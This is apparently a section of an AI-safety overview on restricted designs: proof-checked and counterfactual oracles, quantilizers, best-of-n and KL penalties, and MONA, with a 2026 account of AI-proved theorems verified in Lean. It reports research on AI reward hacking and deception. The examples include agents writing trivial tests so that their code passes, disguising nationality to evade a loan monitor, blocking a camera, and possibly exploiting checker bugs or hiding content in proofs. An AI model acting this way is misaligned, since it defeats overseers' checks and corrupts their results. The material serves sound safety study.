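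Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is also useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob grants that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if people had always had such a box, but he thinks MIRI's research would be ahead by a week or a month. Its researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. If the AI suggested the theorems, it would regain the influence over AI design that the restrictions had removed.

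Arbital concludes that people overestimate how much safety a restriction adds. A system with enough restrictions to be safe often has no obvious use. Anyone proposing a restricted AI should therefore say exactly how they would use it to protect the world, because the details tend to reveal that the plan is unsafe or not useful. A single dialogue can't show that this is true of every design, and several of Bob's objections are only that a much smarter mind might think of something. But Alice's final design does avoid those objections.

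### What a checker guarantees

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker tests every line. If the axioms are sound and the checker works, no false theorem can pass, whatever the prover's goals or reasons for choosing its steps. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding it. A small program that people understand can therefore check proofs from an enormous, opaque prover.

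An output of 1 means that a proof exists. An output of 0 could mean that the theorem is false, that it can't be proved or refuted from the axioms, that the AI failed to find a proof, or that the AI found one and withheld it. People can also ask about the theorem's negation, but if that output is 0 too, they still won't know which explanation is correct.

If the AI can influence the world only through its answers, we can measure that influence by counting the outcomes it can choose among. Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles that number, so k answers allow at most 2^k outcomes. Ten answers allow at most 1,024, and forty allow about a trillion. A checker usually lowers the number. Suppose people submit a fixed list of ten theorems and the AI can prove only four. It can withhold any of those four proofs, but it can't get the checker to accept a proof of any of the other six, so it has 16 possible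 sets of answers rather than 1,024.

Limiting the AI's output restricts its choices but not the damage a choice could do. If people have decided to switch on an untested machine when the output is 1, a single bit could cause a disaster. The restriction makes people safe only if every outcome the AI could select is acceptable to them, which they could check for 8 outcomes but not for a trillion.

### Oracles without a checker

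*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that do not need a proof. One is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a small amount of information, for example by picking from a short list of answers that people wrote beforehand. It can take questions that nobody can state formally, but every answer on the list must be acceptable.

Their counterfactual oracle can give longer answers, and chooses them as if nobody would read them, which is meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a bank asks an oracle how many customers will withdraw their savings next week, and the oracle is scored for accuracy. It could score well by predicting a bank run, because the prediction would frighten customers into causing one. In the counterfactual design, a device randomly erases a few answers before anyone sees them. The oracle earns a score only for erased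 answers, which a machine compares with what later happens. An erased forecast can't frighten anybody, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) includes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning.

The counterfactual oracle works only if the AI is really trying to maximise the score its designers gave it, and Bob's first worry about Alice's plan was that it might not be. A proof checker doesn't depend on the AI's goals. The counterfactual oracle also needs questions whose answers a machine can later score, so it is better suited to forecasting next week's withdrawals than to developing a theory of alignment.

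### Pivotal acts from verified answers

Simon Fischer proposes a more ambitious use of the checker in a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He suggests that people could carry out a pivotal act with the help of an unaligned AI if the AI returns only answers that a machine has verified.

Many problems besides theorem-proving have solutions that are easier to check than to find. For example, an AI could design a computer chip, and a program could check the design against a formal specification. But if a million designs met the specification, the AI's choice among them would give it about 20 bits of influence. Fischer would remove that choice by asking for the shortest valid answer, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so that only one answer counts as correct.

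It is hard to verify that no valid answer is shorter or comes earlier, because an ordinary proof of this could be impossibly long. Fischer's solution is an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the prover unpredictable questions. For example, suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that a stranger claims are different colours. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the stranger whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the stranger could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that exchanges like this can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. People could then extract a whole design one bit at a time, starting by asking whether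 the correct answer begins with 0.

Fischer considers several uses for such a system:

| Use | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding software vulnerabilities, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Making AI more capable | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

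Fischer is confident only about uses that are not pivotal and unsure about those that might be, which is close to Bob's complaint. To request a nanomachine, somebody would have to write down in mathematics what it should do and must not do, and Fischer says he is not qualified to judge how hard that would be. He also acknowledges that the main obstacle to using the system for alignment is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions that matter. Proofs about the effects of an AI's actions in the world face the same obstacle.

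A correct answer can also be harmful. If the AI finds a real vulnerability in a hospital's software, verifying the finding doesn't make it less useful to an attacker. Fischer expects that news of such a system would also increase investment in more capable AI.

He considers silence a potentially fatal problem. An AI might withhold some answers so that people ask different questions and end up following a plan that suits it. People could compare several AIs, or stop using one they suspect, but they would need to know how hard the questions are. They could instead commit in advance to what they will ask after each possible answer. This would stop the AI from exploiting their improvisation, but they might not find a plan that leads to a pivotal act.

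### Trusting the checker

All these guarantees depend on the checking software. Sarma and Hay study mathematical programs as early examples of oracles for a single subject. They compare theorem provers, which derive every step from axioms, with computer algebra systems, which calculate quickly but can be careless about special cases. For example, a computer algebra system may give x^(n+1)/(n+1) as the integral of x^n. When n is −1, this formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is ln x.

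Combining a theorem prover with a computer algebra system makes them more powerful. Sarma and Hay describe a combined system that proved that 5^n is at least n^5 for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither program could do alone. But the combination can be less trustworthy than the theorem prover by itself, and a more general AI could exploit its weak points. Sarma and Hay suggest making the theorem prover verify each step of the algebra, or building a separate checker for the combined system.

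Software bugs became a practical concern in 2026 for users of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people found a number of them in the kernel and other Lean checkers. Some users wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its correctness.

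### AI mathematics in 2026

By then, AI had reached research-level mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

AI systems also began to solve famous open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According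 to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with an internal version of the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the proof relies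 on only three standard axioms. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Five physicists did a similar check of OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. They confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right question, whether the theory is mathematically consistent. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Checking can take much longer when a proof comes without such code. OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

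A Lean certificate covers the theorem but not the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a simple polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model replaced the faulty argument with a correct one, and the Lean code passed. They also found discrepancies between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper but needs five in the code. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. This matters for safety because people who want to learn from an AI's proof will mostly read the paper.

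### What the results mean for the design

The Riemann proof shows that a checker can do what Alice wanted. People with no reason to trust Claude or understanding of its argument became confident in the result within a day. But Alice would have released only one bit. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's Lean files contain about 239 million bytes, or about 1.9 billion bits. Most sequences of that length aren't valid proofs, so the AI had fewer possible outputs than that length allows, but still far too many for anyone to examine them all.

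A long proof can also contain things that its publishers haven't noticed. In November, OpenAI published a paper on how quickly computers can multiply matrices. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found among its intermediate steps what may be a major result about a different problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result and that nobody has confirmed it yet. The result seems harmless, but Bob feared that an AI could hide something dangerous in a similar way.

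These achievements came from general models, not narrow theorem provers. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to The Week's *Proof*. Sarma and Hay expected specialised mathematical software to remain useful as AI advanced, and Lean has remained useful, but mainly for checking proofs. A developer building Alice's oracle with today's best AI mathematicians would therefore have to put a general system in the box and rely on the box for safety.

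None of the results has amounted to a pivotal act. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang-Mills proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. Faster matrix multiplication could eventually make AI cheaper to train, including dangerous AI, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that this depends on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware.

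The few months of mathematical work by OpenAI and Alpöge are a weak test of what verified answers could do for alignment, because the problems had already been stated precisely. The Riemann hypothesis had an expert-checked formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned.

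## Quantilizers: limiting how hard an AI optimises

People who can't state exactly what they want can still give an AI a rough objective, such as making a profit or pleasing human raters. But an AI that maximises a rough objective may find plans that score well and do something its designers never wanted. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which looks for a good plan, rather than the best one, among those a person might have chosen. People can derive the trade-off between a quantilizer's usefulness and its risk, whereas with most designs they have to judge it.

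### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which lists the actions a trusted source, such as a human, might take and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by expected utility, meaning how well they are likely to do on the stated objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q, favouring actions the source takes more often. At q = 100%, the quantilizer imitates the source. As q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring action that the source would ever take.

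MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The table below adds invented numbers for how often human traders and three AIs would choose each of five plans.

| Plan | Expected profit ($ million) | Human traders | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
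| Buy an index fund | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick undervalued companies | 8 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade on statistical patterns | 12 | 9% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Use a new and better strategy | 20 | 0.9999% | 9.999% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| **Average profit** | | **6.7** | **12.8** | **20.1** | **1,000** |

The maximiser always crashes the market. The quantilizer with q = 1% makes three times as much as the human traders and has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a crash.

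### The bound

Let p(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, and actions below the cut-off lose all of it. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares out what remains in proportion to their base probabilities.) Every action therefore satisfies

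Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Suppose each action has a nonnegative cost c(a) that the objective leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. By the inequality above, this is at most 1/q times the sum of p(a)c(a), the expected cost of the base distribution. For catastrophes, let the cost be 1 for an action that causes one and 0 for any other. If actions drawn from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most one time in ten thousand.

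The same limit applies to crashes, fraud and harms nobody has thought of, as long as the source rarely causes them, so nobody has to identify the harms in advance. The quantilizer may be safer than the source, because it drops harmful plans that score badly.

Taylor also proved that no other method of choosing actions can score higher on the objective while giving the same guarantee. A method with this guarantee can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the guarantee would fail if all of the cost came from that action. The highest score within this limit comes from giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does. For a given base distribution, quantilizers with different values of q therefore form a frontier between the score on the objective and the worst-case cost.

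The best point on that frontier depends on how large the hidden cost is. In the trading example, if a crash costs society $10 billion, the quantilizer with q = 1% does best once the expected damage is subtracted from the profit. At $100 billion, q = 10% does better, and at $2 trillion, imitating the human traders is best. But the designers may not know the cost. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns.

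*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, warns that lowering the cut-off seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the trading example, average profit keeps rising as q falls, but the chance of a crash also rises, from 1% at q = 0.01% to 100% at q = 0.0001%.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound accounts for hidden harms, meaning those the objective leaves out, but not for hidden benefits. Suppose half of a source's actions do great hidden harm and the other half do equally great hidden good. The source does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer selects by score, so it might keep only the harmful half. MIRI acknowledges this weakness. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when it matters. Quantilizers give the best guarantee if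 there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

A quantilizer that makes many separate choices has a more serious problem. Suppose it picks each of ten steps from the top 10% of what a person might do at that point. Each step can become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular ten-step sequence can become 10^10 times as likely. A sequence that a person would follow once in ten billion attempts could then become certain.

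This can happen even when each choice is only slightly unusual. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute, where a human trader would be equally likely to do either. Choosing to buy with certainty only doubles the probability of buying. But over the 390 minutes of a New York trading day, the AI could make any sequence of trades about 10^117 times as likely, including one that encodes a message or a short computer program.

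If the harm from each step depended only on that step, the total expected harm would still be at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. This bound can fail for harms that require a combination of steps. An AI takeover could be such a harm if the AI acquired money, then computers, then influence, in steps that each looked ordinary.

The bound holds again if the quantilizer chooses a complete plan from the top 10% of plans, since no plan can then become more than ten times as likely. That is hard to do for a long research project, where each step depends on the results of the last. The plan would have to specify a response to every result, and the designers would need a base distribution over such plans. (Other designs limit how far ahead an AI plans, rather than how carefully it selects.)

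### Picking the best of n answers

AI developers already use a method closely related to the quantilizer, called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, a reward model scores each one by estimating how good it is, and the highest-scoring answer is chosen. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q.

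Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% can both make an answer up to 100 times as likely. The quantilizer's answers score slightly higher on average, because best-of-100 has a 37% chance of drawing no samples from the top 1%. A developer could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 samples and picking one of the best 100 at random. With either method, a tenfold cut in q takes about ten times as many samples.

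The bound protects people from rare disasters but not from common flaws. Shah and colleagues mention that reward models tend to prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are padded, and the reward model scores these above all the others. Best-of-100 would pick a padded answer 63% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would pick one every time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-n is vulnerable to specification gaming when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. It proposes lowering the score of answers that look atypical, rather than keeping the selection close to the original model. This should help against strange answers, but less against padding, which might be quite typical.

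### Penalties for moving away from a base model

Developers can also limit optimisation during training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from a base model. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

Here π(a) is the new model's probability of an action and p(a) is the base model's. The formula averages the logarithm of π(a)/p(a), the factor by which training has changed an action's probability, over the actions the new model takes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that such training, done perfectly, would multiply the base probability of each answer by e^r, where r is the answer's reward on a suitable scale, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. High-reward answers become more likely, but there is no cut-off like a quantilizer's.

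Because the KL divergence is an average, limiting it is a weaker constraint than limiting how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Under the same limit on divergence, another model could take a single one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most 0.01% of the time.

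The penalty works especially badly when the reward contains rare but enormous errors. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If large errors remain fairly common, giving the distribution a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the real goal.

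A KL penalty may do little to prevent this. Suppose an answer with a base probability of one in a million has a reward that is a million points too high. Raising its probability to 0.1% adds about 1,000 points to the average reward, but only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. If the answer's base probability were e^(−1,000,000), as it might be if the probability of an error fell very quickly with its size, the same change would add about 1,000 nats.

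### When the base model is only an imitation

In practice, the trusted source is usually a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that, with such a model, a KL penalty can fail even if the people it predicts are perfectly safe.

They consider an ideal predictor that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis might be that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another might be that they will do so until some unprecedented event, then maximise reward by any means. Past data can't separate the two, because both fit it equally well. If describing the second takes 20 more bits, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the event happens, an AI can switch to maximising reward and continue indefinitely while diverging from the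 predictor by only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening.

The quantilizer's bound still holds here, but it applies to the imitation rather than to the people. If the imitation gives the switch a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise that to one in ten thousand, even though no human would do it.

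Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent based on it to play a teacher, rewarding it when a student's replies had a positive tone. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. With a KL allowance of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored tone gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of the allowance to start the silence and very little to maintain it.

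With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. Even so, 10 nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like that. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. This result is bad but not catastrophic, and the researchers say the models were too weak to test the theory directly.

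As a remedy, the researchers propose a more cautious imitation, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. An AI that stays close to this imitation will, with high probability, stay at least as close to the real person. The researchers don't yet know how to build the imitation efficiently. They also accept that it would sacrifice some capability, and aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance."

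### What the experiments found

Carey's 2019 experiments tested quantilizers on three simple games. In each game, he gave the AI an objective that differed from what he wanted.

| Game | Stated objective | Real objective | What the full optimiser did | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Be as far right as possible | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
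| Hopper | Lean forward | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey made each quantilizer by training a neural network to copy only the highest-scoring fraction of the human games. On the real objective, the quantilizers beat the full optimisers in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 1% was also substantially better than plain imitation of all the human games in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but this holds across all three games only for the optimisers.

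The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so these results don't follow the theory closely. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games. Hopper had about ten times as many.

More recent experiments have tested other ways to limit the same problem. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that a model's parameters change direction much more during training when it learns to game its reward. Restricting training on mathematical problems to directions seen in clean runs delayed the gaming and preserved more of the model's real performance.

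Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used only a reward model based on human preferences, the scores it gave kept rising, but performance on outside tests eventually fell. They then had a language model read the trained models' answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, they could train for longer and got better results on the outside tests.

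Neither method has a bound like the quantilizer's. The penalties address flaws that a language model can detect, whereas a quantilizer also limits harms that nobody has noticed, if the source rarely causes them.

### Is a quantilizer useful enough?

A quantilizer resembles a full optimiser that can send only a few bits. Given a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, an optimiser could do about as well as a quantilizer by sending the position of a good plan, which takes roughly log2(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits at q = 1%. Critics already dissatisfied with low-bandwidth oracles therefore see little new in quantilizers.

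The comparison is fair about usefulness, but less so about safety. An optimiser that can send any 20-bit message might send a short program that does something terrible. A quantilizer is unlikely to send such a program if people would almost never send one. People also don't have to approve every option in advance, as they do with an oracle that picks from a list. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A person who picks at random will probably get a good apple without inspecting any. But this argument is weaker if the base distribution comes from a predictor like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, because that predictor gives some probability to every simple program.

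The base distribution may also contain no plan good enough for the task. If people would find a successful plan with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q, so a 50% chance of success requires q to be no more than 2s. If people would think of a workable pivotal act once in a billion attempts, q would have to be at most one in 500 million. The bound on the risk of a one-in-a-million catastrophe would then be above 100%, which makes it useless. A quantilizer can combine a 50% chance of success with a guaranteed catastrophe risk of at most 5% only if people are at least ten times as likely to choose a successful plan as a catastrophic one.

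Alignment research may suit quantilizers better, because it can advance through many good ideas rather than one extraordinary plan. A system that always worked as well as a researcher does on their best day in a hundred would be very useful. But a project made up of many such days involves many separate choices, so the bound for the whole project would be much weaker than the bound for a single day.

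A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That may hold for a stock trader, but alignment researchers routinely train and run AI systems. If they would occasionally build something dangerous, a quantilizer that imitated them could do so more often.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. Shah and colleagues do not expect limited optimisation to be cost-effective. The loss in performance has probably grown since they wrote in 2025, because developers have found rewards that can be optimised further. Baldo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for language models has moved from human preferences to rewards that a program can verify, which allow much longer training. A developer who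 kept to q = 1% would give up most of what that training adds beyond the best of about a hundred attempts by the base model. Where the best of a hundred human attempts would be good enough, people could make those attempts themselves and pick the best, which satisfies the same bound without advanced AI.

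## Training agents to optimise one step at a time

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when an AI makes many choices in a row, because steps that each look ordinary can add up to a plan that no person would follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method designed for such sequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) explain in *MONA* how an agent could learn to work through a long task even if its training is myopic, meaning that it rewards each step without regard to what happens later.

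### Removing the reward for long schemes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually becomes more likely to take the actions that led to a high total reward. A reward can therefore reinforce an action taken many steps earlier.

This lets an AI learn long plans that people would never have thought of, and some of those plans may be specification gaming. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with multi-step gaming, in which at least two steps increase the reward only in combination. It can be hard to spot, because each step may look harmless and the early steps can undermine the checks on the later ones. Developers usually deal with gaming by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody notices.

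MONA doesn't depend on anyone noticing. After each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Later events have no effect on how training adjusts that step. At each step t, the two methods push the agent towards the action that maximises these quantities:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
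|---|---|
| r(t) + E[γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …] | r(t) + A(t) |

Here r(t) is the immediate reward and A(t) is the approval score. E is the average over everything that might follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

A MONA agent still sees the results of its earlier steps and can respond to them. If an experiment fails, for example, the agent can try something else. But the failure doesn't reduce the reward it received for proposing the experiment, if the proposal looked sensible at the time.

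Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything whose control could raise the agent's reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state of the environment and every later reward. Under MONA, it includes only the immediate result of the current step, the immediate reward and the approval score. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a later opportunity to cheat, even one the overseer would never have detected.

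### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a two-step coding task, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first turned a problem described in English into ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A separate copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

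Suppose, with invented scores, that the agent can write either thorough tests or easy ones, and that both would get a rating of 0.9. Its program would pass 80% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the totals are 0.09 + 0.8 = 0.89 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for easy ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. When MONA updates the test-writing step, it compares only the ratings, which are equal. (An easy test is also less likely to contain a mistake, so the ratings could favour easy tests slightly.)

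The researchers ran each method ten times with the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote for themselves, but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

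The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it something to learn. They believe this affected training in subtle ways.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In another two-step experiment, Gemini decided whether to accept invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The agent first had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

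Across five runs, the ordinary agents scored well above 0.4. Their summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor but still conveyed the nationality in a disguised form. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores. They earned much less measured reward than the ordinary agents, but about as much as an agent can when it decides fairly.

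In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still disguised the information. They suspect Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, developers can't prevent such concealment just by leaving the monitor out of training.

The third experiment used a much simpler agent on a grid of 16 squares, with up to 50 moves. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. This always earned a higher score, because two boxes score at least 1.5 points, even after 50 moves, while one box scores less than 1.

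*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports released data from the neural-network version of this experiment, in which ordinary training produced gaming 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no gaming and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always gamed the reward, and the agent unlearned the habit. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering how to game the reward.

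Their fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to cooperate but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training never produced lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

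### What the overseer can recognise

The table below gives invented scores for three plans an agent might start on, to show the drawbacks of MONA as well as what it prevents.

| Plan | How promising the first step looks | Measured result | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strange but brilliant | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Strange and harmful | 3 | 10 | −100 |

Ordinary training favours the harmful plan, whereas MONA favours the familiar one. If the harmful plan didn't exist, an agent given ordinary training would find the brilliant plan and one trained with MONA would miss it. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from a 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The program's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. An agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely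 to play such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it.

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval score is the total reward that a human expert would collect by taking over after the step. The agent then picks the step that would be best if the expert finished the task. At every step, this choice is at least as good as the expert's own. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward is at least as high as the expert's, and that if the approval scores come from a perfect player, the agent plays perfectly too. But somebody has to supply those scores, and for a new kind of research, people may be unable to say how much a step is worth, even assuming that an expert would finish the work.

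In practice, an overseer can often recognise a good step that they couldn't have thought of. The agent can also explain why a strange step is a good idea before the overseer rates it, so the overseer might approve the brilliant plan in the table. But the agent could learn to give persuasive explanations for bad steps.

Farquhar and colleagues place MONA on a Pareto frontier between an agent's ability to find excellent new strategies and how strong people's evidence is that its actions will be beneficial. MONA lies between imitating an expert and ordinary reinforcement learning, and developers can move along that range by letting training count rewards from the next few steps. In the camera experiment, counting rewards over a longer horizon generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores,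 the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons still gave good performance without gaming.

### How gaming can come back

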